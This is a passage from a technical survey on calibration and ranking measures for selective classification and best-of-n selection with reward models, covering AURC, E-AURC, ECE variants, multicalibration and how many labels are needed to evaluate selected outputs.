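$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-R)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2,$$

where $R$ is how often a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Raising either $R$ or the accuracy $a$ always improves the AUGRC.

AURC lacks this property. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Traub and colleagues found a method that had higher accuracy and better ranking than a rival but a worse AURC. Of the method's 446 mistakes, a few with very high confidence caused the worse AURC, and those were on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

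Whether AURC gives confident mistakes too much weight depends on how the classifier will be used. If it will answer only the most confident 1% of cases, its developer should care almost entirely about confident mistakes.

### Where the gap to a perfect ordering comes from

Rabanser and Papernot ask why real classifiers fall short of the perfect ordering. If a classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, a perfect ordering makes no mistakes until coverage reaches $a$. At any higher coverage $c$, its selective accuracy is $a/c$. The gap at coverage $c$ is this ideal minus the classifier's selective accuracy, and the average gap over all coverage levels is the E-AURC. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap at coverage $c$ by the sum of five terms.

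| Term | What causes it | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input doesn't determine the right answer | Nothing, though repeated labels can measure it |
| Approximation error | The classifier gives worse answers than the input allows | A larger or better model |
| Ranking error | The classifier accepts the wrong cases | A score that orders cases differently |
| Statistical noise | The test set is finite | More test data |
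| Implementation error | Training is imperfect, or the test data differ from the training data | Better training, adaptation to the new data |

Some of the gap may be impossible to close. If a classifier has a 70% chance of being right on every case, no score can separate its correct answers from its mistakes in advance, yet its E-AURC is 0.25.

The ranking term separates out the part that a better score could remove. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true chance that the classifier's answer to case $x$ is right. Let $A_c$ be the cases it accepts at coverage $c$, and $A_c^*$ an equally large group with the highest values of $\eta$. Then

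$$\text{ranking error}(c)=\mathbb{E}[\eta(x)\mid x\in A_c^*]-\mathbb{E}[\eta(x)\mid x\in A_c].$$

The paper's formula for approximation error needs a correction. Suppose every case has a 30% chance of being positive and the classifier always answers "positive". Its accuracy is 30%, so the gap at 30% coverage is 0.7, but the paper's terms add up to only 0.3. The approximation term compares the chance that the classifier is right with the chance that the case is positive, which are equal here, so the term is zero. If it instead measured the accuracy lost by not giving the best answer ("negative", which is right 70% of the time), it would equal the missing 0.4.

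### Better calibration with the same ordering

Recalibrating confidence scores with an increasing function can't reduce ranking error, because it keeps the cases in the same order. At any given coverage, the classifier answers the same cases as before, with the same selective accuracy.

If the threshold is a fixed number, recalibration can change coverage, as it did for the ads at Microsoft, but it only moves the classifier to a different point on the same risk-coverage curve.

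Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The baseline confidence was the probability the network gave to its top class. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain examples during training, and an ensemble combines five separately trained networks. The table gives results for a small network, with figures for Stanford Cars (photographs of 196 kinds of car), from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025).

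| Method | CIFAR-100 E-AURC | CIFAR-100 ECE | Cars E-AURC | Cars ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.176 | 0.110 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.166 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.159 | 0.025 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling removed 94% of the expected calibration error (ECE) but barely changed E-AURC, which measures how far a model's confidence ranking falls short of a perfect one. An ensemble had more than twice the ECE of the temperature-scaled network but a much lower E-AURC. With a larger network, ResNet-18, Rabanser and Papernot found that an ensemble lowered E-AURC from 0.033 to 0.026. In a small test on multiple-choice questions with the 4-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3, temperature scaling again lowered ECE without closing the gap to perfect ranking, while an ensemble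 lowered ECE and narrowed the gap.

This is strong evidence that a large improvement in ECE can leave selection unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the ensemble's advantage comes entirely from better ordering, since combining networks can also raise accuracy, which affects E-AURC. *Towards Better Selective Classification* argues that specialised abstention methods do better because they train a better classifier, not because of how they select cases. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no single best method.

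Selection can improve while calibration gets worse. Lechuga López and colleagues measured how well a model separated intensive-care patients with a condition from those without it, averaging over levels of coverage. Temperature scaling left this measure at 0.705. Giving more weight in training to patients who had rare conditions raised it to 0.764 but more than doubled the ECE. Results varied widely between conditions, so the averages are a poor guide to any one condition.

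### How temperature scaling can change the order

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the class scores within each case, but with three or more classes it can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. If $z_j$ is the raw score of class $j$ and $z_*$ the highest of them, the confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq *}e^{(z_j-z_*)/T}}.$$

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. In the first case, both rival classes score 1 lower than the top class. In the second, one scores 0.1 lower and the other 3 lower.

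| Temperature | Confidence in first case | Confidence in second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 |

Raising the temperature increases every rival's probability relative to the top class. In the first case, both rivals can gain a lot. In the second, the close rival is already nearly as probable as the top class, so only the distant one can gain much. With two classes there is only one rival, so the order can't change. Temperature scaling therefore can't reorder answers for a verifier that outputs only the probability that an answer is correct.

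Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps are rare because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. That isn't enough to show swaps are rare, because in their example the confidences cross at a temperature of about 1.7 and the order stays reversed at every higher temperature. The nearly unchanged E-AURC in their experiments is better evidence that swaps had little effect.

These swaps help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Rabanser and Papernot cite Zhu and colleagues (2022), who argued that calibration can make abstention worse, and Galil and colleagues (2023), who found that temperature scaling can improve it. Whether a method helps depends on how it affects the ranking. Histogram binning, for example, gives every case in a bin the same confidence, so the choice among them is random. Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), whom they also cite, found that histogram binning consistently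 worsened the ranking.

### Ranking errors at low coverage

Rabanser and Papernot also suggest testing for ranking error by training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If the second model can't predict mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, those features may not provide a better ordering. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, the second model had a substantial advantage over the baseline and temperature scaling, but almost none over self-adaptive training or the ensemble.

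Let $G$ be the largest reduction in mean squared error that any such predictor could achieve. Then

$$\text{ranking error}(c)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2G}{c}}.$$

To see why, let $s$ be the classifier's confidence. The best predictor uses $\eta$, so $G$ is the average of $(\eta-s)^2$. The accepted group has the highest confidence, so the ideal group can have a higher average $\eta$ only because $\eta$ and $s$ differ. These differences matter only for cases in exactly one of the two groups, which make up at most $2c$ of all cases. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits their total effect to $\sqrt{2cG}$, and dividing by $c$ gives the bound.

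The paper states the bound as $\sqrt{2G}$, without the $c$, because its proof drops a factor of $1/c$. The omission matters most at low coverage. Suppose the classifier is certain to be right on 1% of cases and has a 50% chance on the rest, but gives every case the same confidence. Then $G$ is about 0.0025 and the paper's bound is 0.07. At 1% coverage, a perfect selector would be right every time and this classifier only 50.5% of the time, so the ranking error is 0.495, which is above the paper's bound but below the corrected bound of 0.70. As in the earlier bounds for best-of-n, a small average error can coexist with a large one in the part of the range that selection uses, with $1/c$ taking the place of n.

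### Choosing cases where the confidence is right

Most selective classifiers keep the cases they are most likely to get right. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) instead proposes keeping the cases where the stated probability is most trustworthy. Its example is a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but a doctor would want to know about the 30% risk.

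If $f(X)$ is the predicted probability that $Y=1$, and $g(X)=1$ means that the selector accepts the case, selective calibration requires

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha,\;g(X)=1]=\alpha$$

for every probability $\alpha$ that occurs among accepted cases. This is calibration among survivors, which Somani and colleagues measured in advertising. Fisch and colleagues train the selector to achieve it.

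Suppose the predicted probabilities are right for 80% of cases and 0.2 too low for the other 20% (with the true probability capped at 1). If both groups have evenly spread predictions, the ECE is about 0.036. A selector that rejects the second group reduces the ECE to zero at 80% coverage. A confidence threshold can't do this, because confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups.

In practice the selector is a small neural network that takes as input the classifier's confidence and several measures of how unusual the case is, such as its distance from the nearest training examples. Training penalises the selector for accepting pairs of cases that have similar predicted probabilities but outcomes far from those probabilities, and another term in the loss keeps it from rejecting everything. Fisch and colleagues train it on altered data, such as photographs with changed contrast, so that it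 learns to detect when the classifier's probabilities become unreliable.

The penalty is only an upper bound on calibration error. A perfectly calibrated 50% prediction is still penalized, because the outcome is always 0.5 away. This could lead the selector to favor confident cases again, but it mostly didn't in the lung cancer test, where the accepted predictions had nearly the same distribution as all predictions.

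That test used 1,337 scans from a hospital whose patients differed from those in the training data. Two others used photographs corrupted in ways that were absent from the selector's training data. Fisch and colleagues report that calibration errors, averaged over levels of coverage, were 18–25% lower than with typical alternatives such as a confidence threshold. On the scans, the confidence threshold mainly kept patients with a low predicted risk and rejected a disproportionate share of those who developed cancer. The method depends on finding alterations that resemble those in the data the classifier will be used on, which is harder for some kinds of data than for photographs.

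Later researchers have combined selective calibration with other methods. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) pair selection with recalibration, because recalibration methods with few parameters often can't fit a complex set of cases. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, uses selective calibration to keep a model well calibrated on familiar inputs while keeping its confidence low on unfamiliar ones.

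### Abstention compared with best-of-n

Abstention compares answers to different inputs, while best-of-n compares answers to the same input, so a score can be excellent for one and useless for the other. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 30% correct. One score depends only on how easy the prompt is. Another scores every correct answer above every wrong answer to the same prompt, but adds the same large random constant to all the scores for that prompt.

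| Score | Accuracy when answering the top-scored half of cases | Accuracy of best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the prompt | 90% | 60% |
| Perfect within each prompt, random constant added | about 60% | 99.8% |

Bradley-Terry reward models can resemble the second score, because their training doesn't determine the constant added to all the scores for a given prompt. An E-AURC computed over answers to many prompts would favour the first score, even though that score doesn't help with best-of-n selection.

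Computing AURC separately for each prompt fixes this, but the result still mostly describes small n. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite AURC as a reweighted error rate. In terms of score rank $u$, the weight is

$$-\log(1-u)=\sum_{n=2}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\;n\,u^{n-1}.$$

Each $n u^{n-1}$ is the density of the winner's rank in best-of-n. The AURC for one prompt is therefore a weighted average of the error rates of best-of-2, best-of-3, best-of-4 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, .... All n above 64 together get a weight of 1/64. AUGRC has the weight $u$, so it is exactly half the error rate of best-of-2. AURC gives little information about best-of-256, even though Traub and colleagues consider it too sensitive to confident mistakes.

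The result about increasing recalibration applies fully to best-of-n, which also depends only on the order of the scores. The advantage of ensembles may not apply, because an ensemble can improve abstention by identifying which photographs are hard, while knowing how hard a prompt is doesn't help to choose between answers to it. Showing that ensembles help best-of-n requires comparing answers to the same prompt.

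Best-of-n also can't decline to answer, so it returns a wrong answer when all n candidates are wrong. A developer can let it decline by showing the winner, the top-scored candidate, only if its score passes a threshold. Scores then have to be comparable across prompts. The developer also has to set the threshold using winners, because Zhuang and colleagues found that thresholds set on individual answers often let through too many errors after best-of-16. A selector of the kind Fisch and colleagues propose would need training on winners for the same reason.

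## Which measures describe error among the selected outputs, and how many labels do they need?

The scores of best-of-n winners can overstate their true values by at most n times the expected calibration error (ECE), so a small ECE is little assurance when n is large. Most alternative measures designed for decision makers apply to one prediction at a time, and they can be zero even when the winners' scores are far too high. Measuring error directly on the selected outputs avoids this problem. It takes a few hundred labeled outputs (ones whose true value someone has checked), whereas a random sample would need tens of thousands to cover the top 1% equally well.

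### Maximum calibration error and decision-time ECE

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any score bin:

$$\mathrm{MCE}=\max_b\,\bigl|\bar v_b-\bar s_b\bigr|.$$

Chatterjee and Barber list the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap in any bin, among the widely used variants of the ECE. If selection changes only how many outputs come from each bin, the overstatement among the selected outputs is a weighted average of the bins' gaps, so it can't exceed the MCE. If the MCE is 0.03, the overstatement is therefore at most 0.03 for every n.

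Decision-time ECE, which Somani and colleagues measured before and after an advertising auction, uses the ECE's formula on the selected outputs only:

$$\text{decision-time ECE}=\sum_b p_b^A\,\bigl|\bar v_b^A-\bar s_b^A\bigr|.$$

Here $p_b^A$ is bin $b$'s share of the selected outputs, and the two averages also cover only selected outputs. Average overstatement can't exceed this sum, because positive and negative gaps cancel in the average overstatement but not in the sum. Selective calibration, from the last section, amounts to the sum being zero with very narrow bins.

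The table applies all three measures to the earlier example, in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are right except in the top 1%, where they are 0.5 too high. In the last column, the error is instead in the bottom 1%, where scores are 0.5 too low. The bins are 1% wide.

| Measure | Error in the top 1% | Error in the bottom 1% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| MCE | 0.5 | 0.5 |
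| Decision-time ECE, best-of-64 | 0.237 | practically 0 |

The MCE is misleadingly high when the error is at the bottom, because best-of-64 almost never returns an output from there. The ECE is tiny in both cases. Only decision-time ECE distinguishes the harmful error from the harmless one. It equals the winners' overstatement here because all the errors have the same sign.

The MCE also depends heavily on the number of bins. With ten bins instead of 100, the top bin mixes the faulty 1% of outputs with another 9% whose scores are right, and the MCE drops to 0.05, about a fifth of the actual overstatement at n = 64. Narrow bins can inflate the MCE instead. With 10,000 labels in 100 bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would typically have an MCE of about 0.12 by chance.

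Decision-time ECE describes one selection rule on one set of prompts. In the example it is 0.020 at n = 4 and 0.462 at n = 256, so a value measured at one n doesn't apply at another. After reinforcement learning, the relevant outputs are those of the trained policy. A low decision-time ECE, like a low ECE, doesn't limit regret.

### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues propose a measure that depends only on the order of the scores. Tail excess is the average true value of the top-ranked fraction $\delta$ minus the average over all outputs:

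$$T_\delta=\frac1\delta\int_{1-\delta}^{1}Q(u)\,du-\int_0^1 Q(u)\,du.$$

Tail excess is the gain from returning a random output from the top fraction instead of from the whole range. A negative value means the top-ranked outputs are worse than average. Tail excess uses ranks within each prompt, so rescaling the scores with an increasing function doesn't change it. It also works for Bradley-Terry scores that have no meaning as probabilities.

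When the error is in the top 1%, those outputs have an average value of 0.495, the same as the average over the whole range, so $T_{0.01}$ is exactly zero. When the error is at the bottom, $T_{0.01}$ is 0.49, almost the same as with no error.

The choice of $\delta$ matters as much as the choice of bins. For public datasets with 32 outputs per prompt, Gui and colleagues used the top 12.5%, or four outputs. In the example, tail excess at that $\delta$ is 0.40 for the faulty score and 0.44 for a perfect one, so it would barely reveal the defect. A positive tail excess also doesn't mean that more draws are safe. If the scores in the top 1% were 0.3 too high instead of 0.5, $T_{0.01}$ would be positive, at 0.20, but the winner's true value would still fall from 0.90 at n = 19 to 0.72 at n = 256. Tail excess compares the top outputs with the average, but a developer choosing n also needs to compare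 them with the outputs ranked just below.

### Calibration within groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall:

$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid s,\;x\in G]=s\quad\text{for every group }G.$$

The groups can overlap, and there can be very many of them, as long as an algorithm can identify their members from the available data.

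This addresses the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, where pooled ECE was zero but the winners' scores overstated their accuracy. If easy and hard prompts are separate groups, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 must become 0.95 and 0.49 on easy prompts, and 0.40 and 0.20 on hard ones. The order of outputs on each prompt doesn't change, so best-of-n returns the same outputs as before, but their scores no longer overstate their accuracy at any n.

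The guarantee covers only the groups someone chose to include. If the reward model can't distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, or nobody lists them as groups, the problem remains. The average score of the rival candidates, which Zhuang and colleagues added to their recalibration, can define such groups without anyone knowing what makes a prompt hard. Testing more groups also takes more labels. Measuring ten bins in each of 20 separate groups, with 385 labels per bin, would take 77,000 labels.

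Rabanser and Papernot test for ranking error by having a second model try to predict the classifier's mistakes. They also treat this as a test of multicalibration, citing a result by Gollakota and colleagues (2025) that strong multicalibration is equivalent to accurately predicting one's own errors.

### Measures built around a single prediction

Another line of research measures miscalibration by the losses it causes people who act on predictions. Three of its measures apply to probability forecasts of one yes-or-no event, such as rain.

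*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who doesn't know what decisions people will make with the forecasts. It uses proper scoring rules, which are penalties, such as squared error, that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability. U-calibration error is the largest amount by which the forecasts do worse than always forecasting the overall frequency, under any bounded proper scoring rule. If this error is low, everyone who acts on the forecasts does almost as well as if they had acted on the overall frequency, whatever their payoffs.

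Zero U-calibration error is a modest standard. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which the forecast is 25% on half the days, when it never rains, and 75% on the other half, when it always does. The ECE is 0.25, but the U-calibration error is zero because these forecasts are at least as useful as a constant 50% for every decision.

Hu and Wu propose a stricter measure, the calibration decision loss (CDL). It is the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain, on average, if someone replaced each prediction with the frequency that actually follows it. Suppose it rains on 20% of days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of days with a 60% forecast, and the two forecasts are equally common. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who carries an umbrella when rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts lead to the same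 choices. But someone for whom getting wet is 1.5 times as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly will carry one at a forecast of 40%, and on those days would do better without it. With a payoff of 1 for staying dry on a rainy day and 2/3 for being unburdened on a dry one, the average loss is 0.17. Hu and Wu prove that

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\le\mathrm{CDL}\le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

CDL is hard to measure from a finite sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every prediction in a finite sample is different, so in hindsight one can replace each with the outcome that followed it. The sample's CDL is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true value is zero. The paper's solution is for decision makers to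 round each prediction before acting on it, so that many predictions share each rounded value and chance errors average out. With $m$ labels, the best number of bins for a binned ECE is around $m^{1/3}$, and its error shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. The paper also introduces a version of CDL with soft bins, whose error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate.

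Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, start from decisions that depend on a threshold, such as cancelling a flight when the predicted chance of severe weather is high enough. Their cutoff calibration error is

$$\Delta=\sup_I\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-s)\,\mathbf 1\{s\in I\}\bigr]\bigr|,$$

the largest average error over any interval $I$ of scores, counting outputs outside the interval as zero. It never exceeds the ECE. A low value guarantees that a threshold decision has an average loss within $2\Delta$ of what any increasing adjustment of the predictions would achieve. That guarantee is empty for regret under best-of-n, because a strictly increasing adjustment never changes which output wins.

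Within an interval, the average error can be as large as $\Delta$ divided by the interval's share of outputs. In the running example $\Delta$ is 0.005, which allows an error of 0.5 in the top 1%, and that is exactly the error there. Cutoff calibration does give a slightly better limit on overstatement than the ECE, though. The winner's density $n u^{n-1}$ rises with rank, so it is a sum of constant weights on intervals that all end at the top of the range. Adding up the limits for those intervals gives

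$$\text{overstatement}\le n\,\Delta,$$

if all prompts share one response curve and one distribution of scores.

Unlike the ECE, $\Delta$ can be estimated reliably without assumptions about the scores. Rossellini and colleagues prove that with $m$ labels the estimate is within about $22/\sqrt m$ of the truth with 95% confidence. This bound is cautious. It gives 0.22 for 10,000 labels, while a perfectly calibrated score with evenly spread values would show only about 0.006 by chance. The defect in the example is 0.005, so 10,000 labels would still be too few to distinguish it from chance.

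In the running example, U-calibration error and CDL are also about 0.005, whether the error is at the top or the bottom. When the error is at the top, the person who loses most acts only on scores above 0.99, which make up 1% of all cases.

### Do these guarantees cover a choice among n?

All three measures assume that someone sees one prediction and decides how to act on it. In the example of easy and hard prompts, the pooled scores are exactly calibrated, so ECE, MCE, U-calibration error, CDL and cutoff calibration error are all zero. Anyone deciding whether to accept a random output could rely on its score. But the winners' scores are on average 0.14 too high at n = 16 and 0.22 too high at n = 64, so a guarantee for single predictions doesn't extend to the best of n.

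Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, allow more than two possible outcomes and several possible actions. In their example, a model predicts the probabilities of various skin diseases from an image, and a clinic chooses a treatment. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted probabilities, $d$ a rule that turns them into an action and $\ell$ the loss. The predictions are decision-calibrated for a set of losses and rules if, for each of them,

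$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat Y,d(\hat p))\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y,d(\hat p))\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome and $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities. The clinic can then calculate its average loss in advance. It also can't do better by following the rule that would be best for a different loss in the set. Both guarantees concern averages over all patients, not any one patient, and the rules can use nothing about a patient except the prediction.

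If the predicted probabilities must be right for every possible combination of values, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues show that it grows only polynomially when the number of actions is limited. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

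Decision calibration can cover best-of-n if one treats a prompt and its n outputs as a single case. The n scores together are the prediction, the action is which output to return, and the loss is 1 minus that output's true value. If one can calculate the average loss in advance, the winners' scores equal their true values on average, so overstatement is zero. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) studies a similar setting, in which a model estimates the loss of every action and the decision maker takes the action with the lowest estimate.

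Testing calibration for every combination of n scores is impractical, since 16 outputs and ten score bins give $10^{16}$ combinations. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which also studies predicting each action's payoff and then picking the highest, notes that full calibration imposes exponentially many such conditions. But zero overstatement is a single condition on the winners, and a developer can test it by labelling winners.

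Bounding regret requires a different guarantee, and *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) provides one for matchings, which pair up items such as workers and jobs. The method makes an initial predictor multicalibrated, using groups based on that predictor's own outputs, and then chooses the matching that looks best under the new predictions. The result is competitive with the best achievable by any post-processing of the original predictions. Returning one of n outputs is like matching a single worker to one of n jobs, so this guarantee is closer to best-of-n than the single-prediction guarantees are. But the method can't recover information about quality that the original predictions lack.

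Thies and colleagues define calibration for whole rankings. They prove that if a model's probabilities for complete rankings are calibrated, its probabilities for which items rank highest are calibrated too. This result applies to choosing among n outputs, but it concerns only their relative quality, and 16 outputs have about 21 trillion possible rankings.

### Tail calibration means something else

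In weather forecasting, "tail calibration" refers to extreme outcomes, not extreme scores. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) considers forecasts that give a full probability distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's rainfall. It checks two things at increasingly high thresholds. If the forecasts give an average 2% chance of more than 50 mm of rain, it should rain that much on 2% of days. On those days, the amount above 50 mm should follow the distribution that the forecasts gave for it.

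Forecasts can predict the right overall frequency of extreme values but badly underestimate their size when they occur. In one example, this happens with forecasts that contain no information about when extreme values will occur. Ordinary calibration tests don't establish whether forecasts are calibrated in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that forecasts can be calibrated overall without being calibrated in the tail, and vice versa.

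A developer using best-of-n knows that the score is extreme and wants to know the true value, whereas Allen and colleagues look at cases where the true value was extreme. Also, an answer that is either right or wrong has no extreme values to examine, and most reward models give a single score instead of a distribution. Tail calibration in this sense therefore gives no assurance about best-of-n winners.

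The table summarises the measures. For tail excess, the second column describes a high value instead of a low one.

| Measure | What a low value guarantees | What can still be wrong | Does it cover the best of n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Small average gap over all outputs | Large errors in the top 1% | Weakly: overstatement is at most n × ECE if prompts share a response curve |
| MCE | Small gap in every bin | Errors that cancel within bins or between prompts | Yes, with narrow bins and a shared response curve |
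| Decision-time ECE | Small overstatement among selected outputs | Regret; results at another n | Yes, at the n tested |
| Tail excess | Top-ranked outputs are better than average | Overstatement; a decline within the top | Partly, through the order of scores |
| Multicalibration | Small gaps in every listed group | Errors in groups nobody listed | Yes, if the groups capture the differences between prompts |
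| Decision calibration | Accurate average losses for listed decisions | Other decisions; individual cases | Only when applied to whole sets of n |
| U-calibration | Forecasts nearly as useful as the overall frequency, or more so | Miscalibration that leaves them better than that | No |
| CDL | Little to gain from recalibrating single predictions | Differences between prompts | No |
| Cutoff calibration | Small total error in every score interval | Large errors in a narrow interval | Weakly: at most n × Δ, if prompts share a response curve |
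| Tail calibration | Accurate forecasts of extreme outcomes | Overstated high scores | No |

### How many labels?

Estimating a success rate $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$m=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

labels. For a rate near one half and a margin of 5 points, that is 385. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to 1,537.

Suppose a developer wants this precision for the top 1% of scores. Only about one in 100 randomly sampled outputs falls in that range, so the developer would need to label about 38,500 of them. But the reward model has already scored the outputs, which takes little compute, so the developer can label only the 385 highest-scoring of the 38,500 and get the same information about the top 1%.

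To evaluate best-of-64, the developer can run it on 385 prompts and label each winner. This requires 24,640 outputs but only 385 labels, and it estimates the winners' success rate to within 5 points. Subtracting that rate from the winners' average score estimates the score's overstatement about as precisely. This design also captures errors that differ between prompts, because it doesn't assume the same response curve for every prompt.

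Each labelled output should come from a different prompt. Labelling five selected outputs for each of 77 prompts also produces 385 labels, but outputs selected for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.5, the 385 labels give only as much precision as 128 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to 8.7.

Other measures need more labels. Decision-time ECE needs enough winners in every bin. With 385 labels in ten equal bins and success rates near one half, a perfectly calibrated score would have a decision-time ECE of about 0.06 by chance. Chatterjee and Barber's alternative avoids this inflation. It sorts the outputs by score, multiplies each output's error $v-s$ by its neighbour's, and averages the products to estimate the average squared gap. Chance errors are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so their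 products average out, while a consistent gap gives positive products. With 385 winners, this method would still detect only typical gaps of about 0.15 or more, so the average overstatement is more useful at this sample size.

Regret needs the most labels, because finding the best available output means labelling every candidate. At n = 64, that takes 24,640 labels for 385 prompts. Labelling only the winner and one random output for each prompt takes 770 labels. This shows how much selection improves on the base policy, but not how much better the selected outputs could have been.

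### Stratified sampling

A developer who hasn't yet chosen n can divide outputs into strata by rank and label a fixed number from each. For example, the strata could be the top 0.1%, the rest of the top 1%, the rest of the top 10%, and everything below. With 385 labels in each stratum, this takes 1,540 labels, while a random sample would need 385,000 to include about as many from the top 0.1%.

The formula for the winner's rank then gives the weight of each stratum. If $W_b$ is the chance that the winner comes from stratum $b$ and $\bar v_b$ is the success rate there, the estimate is

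$$\hat V(n)=\sum_b W_b\,\bar v_b.$$

At n = 16, two thirds of the weight falls on ranks between the top 10% and the top 1%. At n = 256, 70% falls between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and 23% falls within the top 0.1%. In both cases the margin of error is about 4 points if success rates don't vary much within a stratum. If they do, each label needs its own weight, which makes the estimate somewhat noisier. Finding the top 0.1% of outputs for a prompt requires scoring about 1,000 of them.

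### Reusing one labelled pool

With K labelled outputs per prompt, the earlier formula for draws without replacement estimates V(n), the winner's average true value, for every n up to K. Gui and colleagues prove that these estimates are unbiased. Their maths experiments used 256 answers per problem and needed 465,664 labels. Human judges couldn't check that many final answers, though a program can.

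When n is large, many of those labels barely affect the estimate. In a pool of 256, the winner of 64 draws is among the 26 top-scored outputs 99.96% of the time. Labelling only those 26 would reduce the number of labels by 90% and change the estimate by at most 0.0004. At n = 16, the top 26 would include only 83% of winners, so smaller values of n require labels further down the ranking.

Reusing the same labels for different values of n doesn't make the estimates equally precise. At n = 256, only one label per prompt counts, so 500 problems give a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points when accuracy is near one half. Choosing the n with the highest estimate is also subject to the optimizer's curse, so when Gui and colleagues tested for a decline after the best n, they used intervals that account for the search over many values of n.

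### Beyond the size of the pool

Good results up to one n don't rule out a decline at a larger n, so no pool can establish that a rising curve will keep rising. Suppose one output in a million is worthless but gets the highest score of all. A pool of 256 answers to each of 500 problems has only a 12% chance of containing even one such output. Collecting more prompts makes the estimates for n up to K more precise, but the curve could still fall at larger n.

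There is a limit to how fast accuracy can fall, however. One can split kn draws into k groups of n, and the overall winner is always one of the k group winners. If all k are correct, so is the overall winner. The groups are independent for a given prompt, so

$$V(kn)\ge V(n)^k.$$

This also holds for the average over prompts. If accuracy is 80% at n = 256, it is at least 64% at n = 512, but the guarantee falls to 41% at n = 1,024 and 11% at n = 2,560. Without further assumptions, no better guarantee is possible, because the wrong winning answers might all score higher than the right ones.

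Stronger predictions require assumptions about the scores. For errors that are independent of true value, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above $t$ against $t$. If the line keeps getting steeper, the errors are light-tailed and more draws continue to help. A straight line indicates that the benefit of more draws levels off, and a line that flattens indicates heavy tails, under which more draws eventually make the results worse. But a rare source of large errors could lie beyond the highest score in the plot, so they advise against assuming that gains will continue when the number of draws exceeds the size of the pool.

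## Which measures have predicted how selected outputs turn out?

For best-of-n with n up to 32, ordinary rank accuracy has predicted harmful selection about as well as a measure of the top of the score range. It has been a weaker predictor of results after training. The main studies didn't test expected calibration error (ECE) as a predictor.

### What counts as a bad outcome

Most of these studies judge selected answers by how often they are correct or how often people prefer them, but the studies compare the result with different baselines. Suppose a random output is correct 50% of the time, the best-of-8 winner 62%, the best-of-32 winner 60%, and a perfect selector's choice 90%. Best-of-32 is 10 points better than random choice, 2 points worse than best-of-8, which is the best n here, and 30 points worse than perfect selection. Gui and colleagues measure the drop from the best n. Landesberg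 reports recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that selection achieves. For best-of-32, that is 10 of a possible 40 points, or 25%.

The outcomes in the studies below don't measure how far scores overstate quality. If every winner's score were far too high but the winners were still the best outputs available, these outcomes would show no problem. A measure could therefore predict overstatement well and still look useless in this evidence. The outcomes are also averages, so a dangerous answer counts the same as a harmless mistake. An answer that passes an automatic check or pleases a voter counts as good even if it has a fault that the check or voter missed.

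### Sixty-five pairs of task and reward model

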